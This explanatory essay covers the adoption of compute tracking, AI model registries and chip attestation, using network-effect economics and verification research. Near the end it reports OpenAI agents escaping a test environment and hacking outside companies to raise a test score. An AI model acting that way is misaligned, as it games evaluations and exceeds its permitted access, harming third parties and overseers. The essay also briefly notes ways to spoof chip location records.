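# How to get compute tracking, AI model registries and attestation standards adopted: the order of steps

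## What compute tracking, model registries and attestation are, and who has to adopt them

Compute tracking, model registries and remote attestation are three kinds of record-keeping for artificial intelligence. Compute tracking records who holds AI chips, where the chips are and, in stronger forms, how much computing they do. A model registry is an official list where developers register AI models or systems, usually before release. In remote attestation, a device produces a signed record of its identity and software that a distant party can check.

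Different groups want compute tracking, model registries and attestation. The United States limits exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and its officials want to know whether a chip that went to a data centre in Malaysia is still in Malaysia. Regulators that attach duties to large AI models need to know which ones exist. A bank that rents a machine in someone else's data centre would like to know what software is on the machine before sending customer data to it.

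Simple versions of compute tracking, model registries and attestation exist, but adoption lags behind. This is partly because the records are of little use until many parties keep them, and partly because the parties that would have to start keeping them are often not the ones that benefit.

### One record of each kind

*Get inventory report*, a page in the manual for chipmaker NVIDIA's monitoring service, shows a sample entry for one machine. The entry lists the machine's name (node-001), its address in Baltimore with latitude and longitude, the date it joined the service, and the result of its latest integrity check. It also lists the number and type of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) in the machine, along with their serial numbers, unique IDs and firmware versions. A small program on the machine collects details like these and sends them to a central service.

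The specimen's values are placeholders that contradict each other. It lists four GPUs but only two serial numbers, and the integrity status is "Verified" although the overall attestation result is false. This is harmless in a manual, but an export-control officer who found the same contradictions in a real record would have to find out which values were correct.

Tracking can also work without any software on the machine. Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes that makers, sellers and resellers report every transfer of a top-end chip, from manufacture to destruction. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start with: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

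An entry in a model registry might state that Example Labs, an invented developer, trained a model called Example-1 for 100 days on 60,000 GPUs in a data centre in Ohio. It would also give the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model (here 10²⁶), summarise the safety tests and describe the security around the model. Regulators ask for training compute because they treat it as a rough stand-in for how capable, and how risky, a model might be. The items in this entry follow the demands that Belfield found governments making of developers in 2024, though the law has changed since, especially in the United States. The developer submits the information, and the authority lists the model and may ask questions or delay its release. China already has a broadly similar filing system for AI services that the public can use.

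The most technical record is the signed device statement. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what one contains: the hardware model, a unique ID, the driver version (550.90.07, for example), the firmware version, whether secure start-up is on and debugging is off, and a "success" or "fail" result showing whether the software measured on the chip matches the reference values. The chip signs its report together with a random number that the requester has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. None of the 31 items in version 3.0's detailed list covers where the chip is, who owns it or what it is computing.

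A relying party is anyone who acts on a registry entry or an attestation, such as a regulator, a buyer or a customs office. The term comes from computer security. Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA use it in a draft standard, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), which sets out what a relying party needs to see before trusting a processor and GPU together in Microsoft's cloud.

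### Who acts, who pays and who gains

| | Who must act first | Who pays | Who benefits | Who relies on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute tracking** | Chipmakers, which build the tool and know where they shipped each chip | Chipmakers for the tool; cloud firms for installing it and answering questions | Export-control agencies; cloud firms, if enrolment gets them chips | Regulators, customs offices, governments of countries that chips pass through |
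| **Model registry** | A regulator, which opens the list and decides what goes in it | Model developers, in staff time, delay and disclosure; the regulator, in staff | The public; developers, if a filing opens a market | Regulators, business buyers, foreign governments deciding whether to admit a model |
| **Remote attestation** | Chipmakers, which put a secret key in each chip | Chipmakers for design; cloud firms for newer chips and upkeep | Customers with sensitive data; cloud firms that can charge them for the assurance | Cloud customers, model developers that rent machines, inspectors |

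Of the three measures, attestation most directly benefits the firms that have to adopt it. A cloud firm that can prove what software is on its machines can sell that assurance to a bank. With compute tracking, a cloud firm in Kuala Lumpur may do the work while the main beneficiary is an agency in Washington.

NVIDIA's tracking tool is free, but companies that adopt it spend staff time, accept some exposure and risk slower sales. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), Martin quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia, as saying that new US licensing rules there add another layer of compliance for honest customers who had already passed screening. Rudometkin was less concerned about the tracking tool, and said his company will install it if promising to do so helps customers get approval for GPUs.

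The tool is also useful to cloud firms themselves. In its launch post, NVIDIA (2026) advertises the service as a way to spot overheating, failing hardware and idle capacity. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists warranty, repair and inventory as the reasons for collecting a GPU's serial number. An export-control officer wants the same number for a different purpose, and the operator doesn't have to enter anything extra to supply it.

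Developers get less from a model registry. Belfield argues that the burden would be light, because only a few companies carry out the largest training runs and compliance costs little compared with the run itself. That is probably right about the paperwork, but developers may be more bothered by waiting for an answer, or by telling a government about a model before competitors know that it exists.

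Foreign governments can support compute tracking or oppose it, and a feature that reassures one can lead another to refuse the chip. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged NVIDIA to disclose which companies buy its GPUs, to prevent unauthorised re-export, according to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. China's cybersecurity regulator, by contrast, questioned NVIDIA over whether location features could serve as back doors for the United States, which NVIDIA denies, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

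### How the three depend on one another

A regulator could check the 10²⁶ operations declared in the invented entry against the chip time they would require. An NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre GPU, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At 40 per cent of that, a plausible average for training, it does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ an hour. The declared run would therefore need about 70 million chip-hours, or about 29,000 chips working for 100 days.

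The data centre has 60,000 chips, which provide 144 million chip-hours over the same period. Subtracting the declared run leaves about 75 million, enough for an undeclared second run of the same size. The developer may well have used those hours to serve customers, but the regulator can't ask about them without knowing how many chips there are, and the registry form gives only the developer's own unverified count.

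Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would first locate the chips, then rule out facilities that could not support a large training run, and then check what the remaining ones are doing. A data centre would record its chips' work and try to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. They consider this hard to do well. Developers can spread one training run over many smaller sites, and better algorithms get more out of each chip-hour, so the records have to cover more and more sites to provide the same assurance.

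Chip records have their own weakness, because most of them begin as somebody's report. NVIDIA will digitally sign a customer's inventory, but NVIDIA's *Reports* says the signature proves only that NVIDIA's service produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. The contents can still be wrong. For example, the records include a "compute zone", which groups machines by data centre, state or country, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. NVIDIA says that in later versions the program on the operator's own machine supplies the zone, or else it stays "Unassigned". A dishonest operator could presumably supply a false one.

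Attestation closes part of that gap. A valid signed statement is strong evidence that a genuine chip with a particular ID exists and runs known firmware, so an operator cannot fill a list with invented serial numbers. The statement does not include the chip's location, which takes an extra step to check. A server at a known place sends the chip a question and times the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so an answer that comes back within two milliseconds came from no more than 200 kilometres away. A slow answer proves much less, since the network may be busy. The test works only if the right chip signs the answer. As Scher and Thiergart point out, anyone who extracts the chip's private key can answer from somewhere else.

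Attestation also helps a model registry catch a developer that files safety results for one model and then quietly sells access to a different one. Scher and Thiergart suggest running both the tests and the deployed model inside a protected area of the chip, which can show that both use the same code and model weights (the numbers that training produces). They doubt that existing chips would withstand attacks by a determined state.

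None of these links is absolute. Inspectors can count chips by hand, and Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. A registry can start with unchecked declarations, which will catch honest mistakes and give the regulator a list of people to contact, but will do little against a developer who lies.

### The sequencing problem

An empty registry attracts no users, and without users, nobody adds entries to it. This results from a network effect, in which a standard becomes more valuable to each user as more others use it.

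A customs officer who looks up a server's chips in a registry learns little from a missing serial number unless nearly all lawful chips are enrolled. Suppose, for illustration, that one chip in a hundred on the market was smuggled and that smugglers never enrol. If half of all lawful chips are in the registry, a missing serial number raises the chance that the chip was smuggled from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. At 95 per cent enrolment the chance is about 17 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is about half. For this purpose, most of the registry's value generally comes from the last few per cent of enrolment, long after the first firms have borne their costs. NVIDIA announced on November 30, 2026 that its service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The company runs several times as many in its own cloud business alone, so a missing entry still means very little.

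The effect is weaker for attestation. A cloud firm and a bank can use it between themselves even if nobody else does. Wider use still helps, because more software can check the statements and more buyers know to ask for them.

Lawmakers hesitate to require a tool that does not exist, and firms hesitate to build one until a law requires it. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify that they have not been diverted, has run into both problems. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking duties "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who backs the bill, has since said that NVIDIA's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible,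 Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays this from MIT Technology Review. By Foster's account NVIDIA never put it in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster is right, the technology was less of an obstacle than the public argument suggested, but he had only a private remark with which to answer a formal objection.

The bill's wording may even reward delay. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which would give the government up to a year to impose the duty, using "techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". On one reading, the less the industry has built by enactment, the less the law can require of it. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher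 curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), but as of December 5 it was not yet law.

Waiting also adds to the installed base, the equipment and models already in use when a rule starts, which are harder to bring under the rule. NVIDIA's service can track the company's older Hopper chips, but Converge Digest reports that the service can attest only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Models are harder still to reach, because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Belfield argues that chips go out of date so quickly that anyone competing at the frontier must keep buying new ones, and each purchase is another chance to apply the rule. This is a good argument about training the largest models but a weaker one about running them, since a chip too slow for the next big training run can still serve a finished model for years.

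## Finding out why nobody adopts first

A cloud firm that has not enrolled its chips in a tracking service may be waiting for other firms to go first, or it may not intend to enroll whatever they do. An outsider cannot tell which from the missing record. But a waiting firm needs a reason to believe that others will enroll, while an unwilling one must be paid or required to do so.

### A model of adoption

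Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, modelled why security upgrades to the internet spread so slowly. Adopting an upgrade has a fixed cost, c, for each user and a benefit that depends on who else has adopted. The benefit never falls when another user adopts. In the simplest version, every user gets the same benefit, B(x), which depends only on x, the share of users who have adopted.

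A user adopts once the benefit, B(x), exceeds the cost, c. Ozment and Schechter assume that users can adopt instantly and lose nothing by waiting, so nobody has a reason to adopt at a loss in the hope that others will follow. The upgrade spreads by itself only if users can adopt in some order where each one's benefit exceeds its cost on the day it joins. The bootstrapping problem is that if no such order exists, adoption never starts, even where a whole group would gain by adopting together.

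Suppose adopting costs a firm 30 and brings it a benefit of 100x, where x is the share of firms that have adopted. When one firm in ten has adopted, the benefit is only 10, so the next firm stays out. At 30 per cent, the benefit equals the cost. Above that, each firm that joins gains and raises the benefit for the others, until everyone has adopted and each firm is 70 better off. Thirty per cent is the tipping point, the share of adopters above which the next firm gains by adopting without outside help.

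A subsidy of 15 halves the cost and lowers the tipping point to 15 per cent of firms. The subsidy can end once 30 per cent have joined, because the benefit then covers the full cost.

Suppose instead that the benefit is only 20x. Even with full adoption, each firm gets 20 at a cost of 30 and so loses 10. There is therefore no tipping point, and recruiting more firms does not help. A subsidy of 15 per firm creates a tipping point at 75 per cent adoption, but the payer has to keep paying it to every firm.

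These results depend on using a straight line. Ozment and Schechter prefer a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens, because the first few connections are usually worth the most. One such curve, 100 × log₁₀(1 + 9x), also reaches 100 at full adoption, but its tipping point is only 11 per cent.

In the customs registry described earlier, where one chip in a hundred is smuggled, the benefit curve bends the other way, because most of the value comes with the last few per cent of enrolment. Suppose an adopter's benefit equals the percentage chance that an unlisted chip is smuggled. If adopting costs 30, the tipping point is at about 98 per cent enrolment. Almost all of that enrolment would have to come from motives other than catching smugglers.

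### The cost of turning people away

Authentication, which lets a receiver check where a message came from, is harder to get adopted at first than other upgrades. Ozment and Schechter explain why using email. Suppose Bob receives an unsigned message that seems to come from Alice. It is a forgery if Alice signs all her mail, but it may well be genuine if she has never adopted signing, and Bob doesn't know which is the case. If he accepts unsigned mail, he loses most of the protection that signatures offer, but if he rejects it, he can't get mail from anyone who hasn't adopted signing yet.

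A bank that wants proof of what software a rented machine is running has the same problem. It benefits only if it refuses machines that can't provide the proof, but as long as few machines can provide it, refusing the others leaves the bank with little to rent.

Suppose turning away non-adopters costs 60(1 − x), which is 60 when nobody has adopted and zero when everybody has. Adopting then costs a total of 30 + 60(1 − x), or 90 − 60x. This equals the benefit of 100x when x is 90/160, so the tipping point rises from 30 per cent to 56 per cent. The subsidy of 15 lowers it only to 47 per cent.

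A trusted list of adopters helps far more. Ozment and Schechter studied a security extension to the internet's address directory that would let a domain publish a signed statement that it authenticates its messages. Bob could then reject unsigned mail from domains on the list and still accept it from the rest. He would no longer have to cut off people who hadn't adopted, so the tipping point would return to 30 per cent.

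A chipmaker could publish a similar list of the chips that can attest. A buyer could then refuse a newer Blackwell that doesn't produce a signed statement but still accept an older Hopper, which NVIDIA's service cannot attest. The weakness is that a provider that wanted to avoid attestation would presumably rent out Hoppers.

### Would this party adopt if all the others did?

A firm that is sure everyone else will adopt also adopts if its benefit is 100x, since 100 is more than 30, but still refuses if its benefit is 20x. So the question to ask about any party holding back is whether it would adopt if it were sure that all the others would. If every party would, they face a coordination problem caused by a lack of confidence in each other.

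A no is harder to interpret. Suppose that universal chip tracking is worth 100 to every cloud firm, perhaps because governments then relax their export limits, but that a firm that stays out while the others join still gets 80. Joining would gain that firm only 20 more and cost it 30. The firms then face a free-rider problem, because each would be 70 better off if all joined than if none did, but would do better still by staying out while the others join.

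A firm might also say no because the tool is worth 20 to it and nothing to anybody else. In that case the tool costs more than it brings and should not spread, and nobody is free-riding. A second question separates the two cases: would the firm prefer everyone adopting, itself included, to nobody adopting? Only a free-rider would say yes.

That second answer does not settle whether a rule is worth making, because the benefits may go to somebody else. For Ozment and Schechter, a deployment improves welfare if the total benefits to all adopters exceed their total costs, even if some adopters lose. The winners could in principle compensate the losers, but the gains are often spread over so many people that nobody can collect them. A planner must then fund the losers or face their resistance. For chip tracking, the total would also have to include gains to governments and the public, which are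 hard to price.

**A cloud firm** gives different answers for different tools. It can sell attestation to a single bank, so it hardly needs to think about other cloud firms. With tracking, it gains little from rivals' enrolment except that they bear the same burden. It wants a licensing office to count enrolment in its favour, and Rudometkin, the server-company executive, offered to install NVIDIA's tool on just that condition. "All the others" in the diagnostic question therefore has to include the relying parties, because a cloud firm may be waiting for an official in Washington rather than for its competitors.

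**A chip smuggler** would answer no to both questions. As others enrol, an unlisted chip becomes more conspicuous, but untracked chips probably also become scarcer and sell for more. Neither effect makes honest enrolment attractive. The smuggler would prefer that the registry did not exist, so this is not free-riding. A planner should leave smugglers out of the count of possible adopters and expect some of them to submit false entries.

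Whether a frontier developer files with a model registry probably depends on the registry's design. If filing takes a week of staff time and rivals file too, the developer loses almost no ground, and the trust that registered models earn from the public or a foreign market may be worth the effort. If filing can delay a release by two months, the developer does best when its rivals wait and it doesn't. Adoption changes from a coordination problem to a free-rider problem once avoiding the delay is worth more to the developer than all the benefits of filing.

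**A rival state** is the hardest to diagnose. It will refuse a tool that lets another country inspect its chips and gives it nothing in return, and China's questions to NVIDIA about back doors are consistent with this. A state that mainly fears being overtaken in secret would accept checks that apply to both sides, but one that hopes to overtake others in secret would rather they complied while it carried on unchecked. Both refuse to go first, so an observer can learn very little about a state's motive from its refusal.

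Asking the parties directly is not reliable either, since a firm may be more confident in private than its trade group is in public, as NVIDIA was by Congressman Foster's account. Conditional pledges are somewhat better evidence, but a firm that signs a binding promise to enrol if every competitor signs too shows only that it prefers everyone enrolling to no one enrolling. A free-rider would sign as readily as a firm with a coordination problem, because refusing would stop the scheme. A firm gives stronger evidence that it is not free-riding if it keeps an unenforceable promise after the others have enrolled.

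### Why willing parties still wait

In 1974, Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Laboratories, worked out much of the theory of waiting for others to adopt while studying how to launch a video telephone service. *Jeffrey Rohlfs’ 1974 Model of Facebook* (Schmalensee, 2011) introduces and reprints his paper. In his model, people differ in how much they care about the service. A person with interest w gets a benefit of w times f, where f is the share of the population already subscribing, and subscribes if that benefit is at least the price, p. If interest is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of people who want to subscribe is 1 − p/f.

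At a price of 0.21, the share of the population that subscribes can hold steady at zero, 30 per cent or 70 per cent. If it falls just below 30 per cent, some subscribers find the service no longer worth the price and leave, which makes it less attractive to the rest, and the share shrinks to zero. If it rises just above 30 per cent, it grows on its own to 70 per cent. Rohlfs used the term "critical mass" for the level that a service has to get past, which is the tipping point again. At any price above 0.25, the only level that can last is zero, even though three-quarters of the population would pay more than 0.25 if everybody subscribed.

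In this version, growth stops at 70 per cent because the remaining people care too little to join, a problem that the simpler model does not show. That share is enough for a video telephone service but not for a customs registry. With 70 per cent of lawful chips on the list, the chance that an unlisted one was smuggled would still be only about 3 per cent, so a registry could pass its tipping point and grow without help yet be nearly useless at the border.

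Rohlfs also distinguished whether a service could sustain itself at some size (its viability) from how it could reach that size from nothing (the start-up problem). He considered offering the service free to a chosen group for a limited time, and warned that "half measures are worse than useless", since a launch that falls short of critical mass loses everything spent on it.

A service can start more cheaply when people mostly want to use it to reach a few contacts of their own. Two or three of them can then be enough to sustain it, and the seller can add such groups one at a time. Schmalensee points out that Facebook's strategy of launching at one university after another could have come straight from this part of the paper. Attestation can spread in the same way, since a cloud firm and a bank are enough to sustain it, whereas two cloud firms that enrol their chips in a tracking service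 are not enough to sustain that service.

The order in which parties would join can matter as much as how many want to. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the share of a group that must act before the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs for that person, who then acts too. In the linear example above, a firm with a cost of 30 has a threshold of 30 per cent, and one with a cost of 5 has a threshold of 5 per cent.

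Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot may start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others they need to see rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the first rioter. The crowd would be almost identical, but it would produce one rioter instead of 100.

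Granovetter warned that it is hazardous to infer what the members of a crowd want from what the crowd does. The same applies to a stalled standard. If only one cloud firm has enrolled, the others are not necessarily hostile. They may each be waiting for more firms to join, with none willing to go second. A planner who gets one firm to go second, perhaps by cutting the cost for a mid-sized company, could gain many more adopters as others follow.

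Real groups are probably less brittle than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran the model on a computer and gave each person a small chance of acting before their threshold was reached or failing to act after it. Most of the unexpected failures disappeared, because occasionally someone acted early by chance and kept the cascade going. A little randomness could even start a cascade in a group where nobody was willing to go first. But the effect was much stronger in large groups, so it is less reassuring when only a few parties matter, such as the six companies whose chip reports Belfield thinks would be enough to start with.

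A simulation closer to computer security also produced all-or-nothing results. In *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols* (2006), Chan, Dash and colleagues studied proposals, none of which had caught on, to secure BGP, the protocol internet networks use to tell one another where to send traffic. They chose a set of initial adopters, such as military networks, universities or the largest internet providers. They then repeatedly went through the remaining networks and added each one whose immediate gain in security exceeded the cost of adopting. Below a certain cost every network adopted, and above it almost none did.

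Stronger protection raised this limit a good deal. Against the attacker that Chan and colleagues considered more realistic, a protocol could spread at costs up to ten times as high if it secured the whole route rather than only part of it. A stronger standard can therefore be easier to launch than a weak one, even if it costs more.

They caution that their simplifications rule out direct predictions. Giving every network the same cost, for example, probably makes the drop sharper than it would be in practice. Still, if a similar drop exists for AI chips, a modest cost saving will raise adoption a great deal when costs are near the limit but hardly at all when they are far above it.

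In that simulation, networks consider only what they would gain today. Firms that buy equipment to last for years also have to guess who else will buy it. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, assumed that customers form expectations about the size of each network before they buy, and looked for outcomes in which those expectations come true. There may be several such outcomes. In the linear example, every firm adopts if they all expect the others to adopt, and none adopts if they all expect nobody to. Both outcomes are possible with the same standard at the same price.

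When all the rival products work together, customers no longer have to guess which network will win, and Katz and Shapiro's model has only one equilibrium. This depends partly on their assumption that some customers would buy even if the network were empty, so compatibility alone would not get a registry adopted if it is worthless to its first member. The result is still a reason to prefer one common record format to competing trackers from several chipmakers. But in the same model, firms with good reputations or large existing networks tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would increase the total benefit to firms and customers. NVIDIA has both, so it may not be eager to make its tracking service work with a rival's.

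Expectations matter less when a choice is easy to undo. Rohlfs wrote when customers rented their telephones and could return them, and Schmalensee argues that this makes Rohlfs's model a better fit for services that people can easily leave or combine. An operator can install a monitoring program and remove it a month later, but a designer who builds a key into a chip is committed for a whole product generation. A developer that has told a government about an unreleased model can't take the information back, so it has more reason to wait and see what others do.

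Old equipment gives willing adopters another reason to wait. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) showed that when users can move to a new standard only gradually, the early ones bear a disproportionate share of the burden of incompatibility. The result can be "excess inertia", in which users stay with the old standard although switching would be better overall. An industry may also switch too fast, because those who switch ignore the loss to users stranded with old equipment. An attestation rule that made every Hopper chip unsaleable overnight might do this kind of harm.

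In an earlier paper, *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Farrell and Saloner found that firms unsure of each other's preferences can get stuck on an inferior standard, even if all of them would welcome the change. Firms that know they have identical preferences do not get stuck. A public statement of willingness therefore has some value, but a private remark to a congressman, like the one Foster described, does not reassure other chipmakers.

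### A guarantee that need never pay out

If the parties hold back only because they doubt that others will adopt, somebody can insure them against being the only adopter. Dybvig and Spatt (1983), in *Adoption externalities as public goods*, studied adoption problems in which one outcome is better for everyone than all the others. They concluded that a government may have a useful role even if it transfers no money once the parties reach that outcome. In his Nobel lecture, *Multiple Equilibria*, Dybvig (2022) explained that the government can guarantee a minimum number of adopters, and that this promise costs nothing if it works. He compared it to deposit insurance, where depositors who know that their money is safe have no reason to run on the bank, so the insurer does not have to pay them.

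Suppose 100 firms each have a benefit of 100x and a cost of 30, and a government promises that adopting will be worth at least 40 to each firm. If only ten firms adopt, each gets 10 from the standard and 30 from the government. Adopting leaves a firm at least 10 better off whatever the others do, so every firm adopts. Once all 100 have adopted, the standard is worth 100 to each and the government owes nothing. The most the government could owe is 400, if exactly 20 firms adopted and it owed each of them 20.

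The usual alternative to a guarantee is a discount for early adopters, which Rohlfs proposed. Dybvig notes that a discount costs money even when it succeeds. If the same firms joined one at a time and considered only the benefit on the day they joined, making up the difference for the first 30 would cost 435. A guarantor would risk about the same sum but expect to spend none of it.

Dybvig's lecture discusses only banks when it explains how such promises fail, but the same reasoning applies to adopting a standard. Depositors may still run if they doubt that the central bank will lend, for instance because it might decide that a bank's shortage of cash is due to fraud. In the adoption example, a firm that fears being the only adopter gets 1 from the standard and is promised another 39. It must believe that payment is at least 74 per cent likely before adopting is worth 30. It may not believe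 that if the payment depends on next year's budget vote.

A limit on the payment can also stop it from working. Dybvig recalls the failure of the American bank Continental Illinois, where large uninsured depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Regulators then covered most of them anyway, so they bore the cost of full insurance but got only part of its benefit. If the government in the example capped its payments at 20, a lone adopter would spend 30 and get back 21, and no firm would risk going first.

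A guarantee can also fail in a more basic way, which the diagnostic question should catch in advance. If the benefit is 20x, the same promise of 40 still persuades all 100 firms to adopt, but the standard is then worth only 20 to each. The government has to pay each firm the other 20, so the guarantee becomes an ordinary subsidy costing 2,000. This would probably happen if the government offered a guarantee to parties with a free-rider problem.

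Somebody would also have to decide what counts as adoption and check that firms have done it. Otherwise, a cloud firm with a guarantee could enrol ten old servers and file a claim as an adopter. Deposit insurance similarly needs supervisors to stop banks from taking too much risk with insured money.

### When adopters gain nothing from the tool

All of these remedies assume that adopters benefit from the tool. A sceptic could reply that governance tools mostly benefit others. If a firm would gain nothing however many others adopted, it stays out because joining costs money, and network effects explain none of the delay. There is then no tipping point to reach, and convincing the firm that others will adopt would not change its decision.

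This objection is largely right for compute tracking alone. A cloud firm in Kuala Lumpur gains almost nothing when a competitor in Johor enrols, and fleet monitoring, the one clear private benefit of NVIDIA's tool, works just as well if only one customer uses it. The objection is weaker for model registries and weakest for attestation. It also covers only the firms that supply the records. Customs offices and buyers have their own reason to wait, because records that few firms keep are hardly worth consulting.

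The people who design a scheme can often add to the adopter's benefit, which the sceptic also treats as fixed. One benefit they can add is mutual assurance. A developer that delays a release to run safety tests would like to know that its rivals are doing the same, and a registry offers more of that knowledge as more developers file, so the benefit rises with x. But developers that have not filed can read a public list too. The assurance draws in new members only if the registry reserves some of it for members, for example by showing detailed filings only to developers that have filed their own. States can apply the same principle by opening their data centres only to inspectors from countries that open theirs.

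Market access is the other way, and probably the stronger one. Let y be the share of the market in which buyers accept only cloud firms that can show a valid record. A cloud firm gains 100y from adopting and pays 30, so it adopts once y passes 30 per cent. The buyers face the checker's problem, so they start to insist on a record only when 56 per cent of cloud firms have adopted. When no firm has adopted and no buyer insists, neither side moves, because firms have no customers who require a record and buyers who required one would have no firm to buy from.

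There are two ways to end this deadlock. One is to recruit 56 per cent of the cloud firms. The other is for buyers and licensing offices that control a little over 30 per cent of the market to start insisting on adoption, after which all the cloud firms adopt and the remaining buyers can insist at no extra cost. The first to insist take a heavy loss until supply catches up, so they need a motive beyond their own purchases. A government with export controls to enforce already has one. Network effects matter here, but almost entirely between firms and the parties that check them, rather than from one firm to another.

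Offering access in return for enrolling works only on those who want that access. A cloud firm that needs American chips has a strong reason to enrol. A developer whose customers are all in a country without a registry has a weaker one, and a state determined to make its own chips has very little reason to.

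## Deciding whether to build before anyone has to use it

Guarantees, trusted lists and market access can persuade firms to adopt a tool only if the tool exists. Much of the equipment that rival states would need to check compliance with an agreement on AI does not exist yet. Somebody has to decide whether to pay to develop it now or wait until a law or treaty requires its use.

The argument for building early has four premises:

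1. The tools take years to make.
2. Political demand for them may come suddenly.
3. A tool that works makes an agreement more likely.
4. Building early costs little compared with being unready.

Tools that take a long time to build are a problem only if demand for them comes with little warning, so the case for building early depends on both the premise about lead time and the one about sudden demand. The premise about agreements strengthens the case but isn't required, since a government could build early just to be ready.

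### The tools take years to make

Scher and Thiergart ask which ways of checking an agreement a willing government could introduce quickly. Inspectors could start counting chips as soon as governments let them into the data centres. Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers would take less than a year to arrange. Most of the technical methods need years of research first, and Scher and Thiergart list the work that has to start early.

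| Work to start early | Lead time | Why it is slow or urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Secure processors that watch an AI chip from inside a tamper-proof case | 1–3 years as an addition to existing machines | Rival states must both trust the design, and few precedents exist |
| New AI chips with stronger security | 2–5 years | New chips need time to replace the old ones |
| A data centre that rival states both trust | Perhaps years of collaboration | Any supplier could have hidden a back door in the hardware |
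| Tracking of existing chips and of the chip supply chain | Not estimated | Chips already sold lack secure location checks, and secret production would defeat any count |
| Chips that can run models but not train them | At least 2 years, plus mass production | They help only once they are a large share of all chips |
| Security for model weights | Perhaps many years | Once weights leak, nobody can monitor every copy of the model |

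*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. These include counting operations on the chip, proving what a training run did, and enforcing limits in hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip counting would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to reach enough of the world's chips. By that estimate, a project that began in December 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. This is slower than Scher and Thiergart's estimate for new chips, which also includes the time needed to replace existing ones.

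A government in a crisis might move much faster than these estimates suggest. Scher and Thiergart themselves think that minimal versions of many tools would take only months if a national government prioritized them. AI could also do much of the engineering. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models were already writing most of the code added to its codebase (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some of the hardware already exists too. NVIDIA's H100 has counters for operations, memory access and power use, which Ansari considers the cheapest starting point for metering.

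But faster engineering does little to shorten the steps that take longest, which are manufacturing, replacing old chips and getting a rival to trust the result. Minimal versions are also the easiest to cheat. Ansari points out that firmware can access the H100's counters, because NVIDIA designed them for debugging and not to resist the chip's owner. So the premise holds for hardware that has to withstand a hostile state, but not for inspections, interviews and software that cooperative firms install, as NVIDIA's tracking service already shows. Passing a law first doesn't remove the wait either, as the EU found when its AI rules came before the technical standards that firms needed to comply.

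### Demand may come suddenly

Frightened governments can cooperate quickly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks as examples, and suggests that a terrorist attack using AI, or a near miss, could have a similar effect.

A smaller alarm came on July 21, 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of fast development, then said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

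A week after the disclosure, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by the beginning of August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a set level of capability appear in a country or worldwide.

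The signatories of the frontier lab employees' open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that this made the letter possible, since people who disagree about whether a slowdown is necessary can still agree to prepare for one. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The letter describes each company as under pressure not to slow down alone, which sounds like a coordination problem. But signing commits nobody to slow down once the tools exist, so, as with the conditional pledges discussed earlier, a free-rider could sign as sincerely as a company that would slow down if others did.

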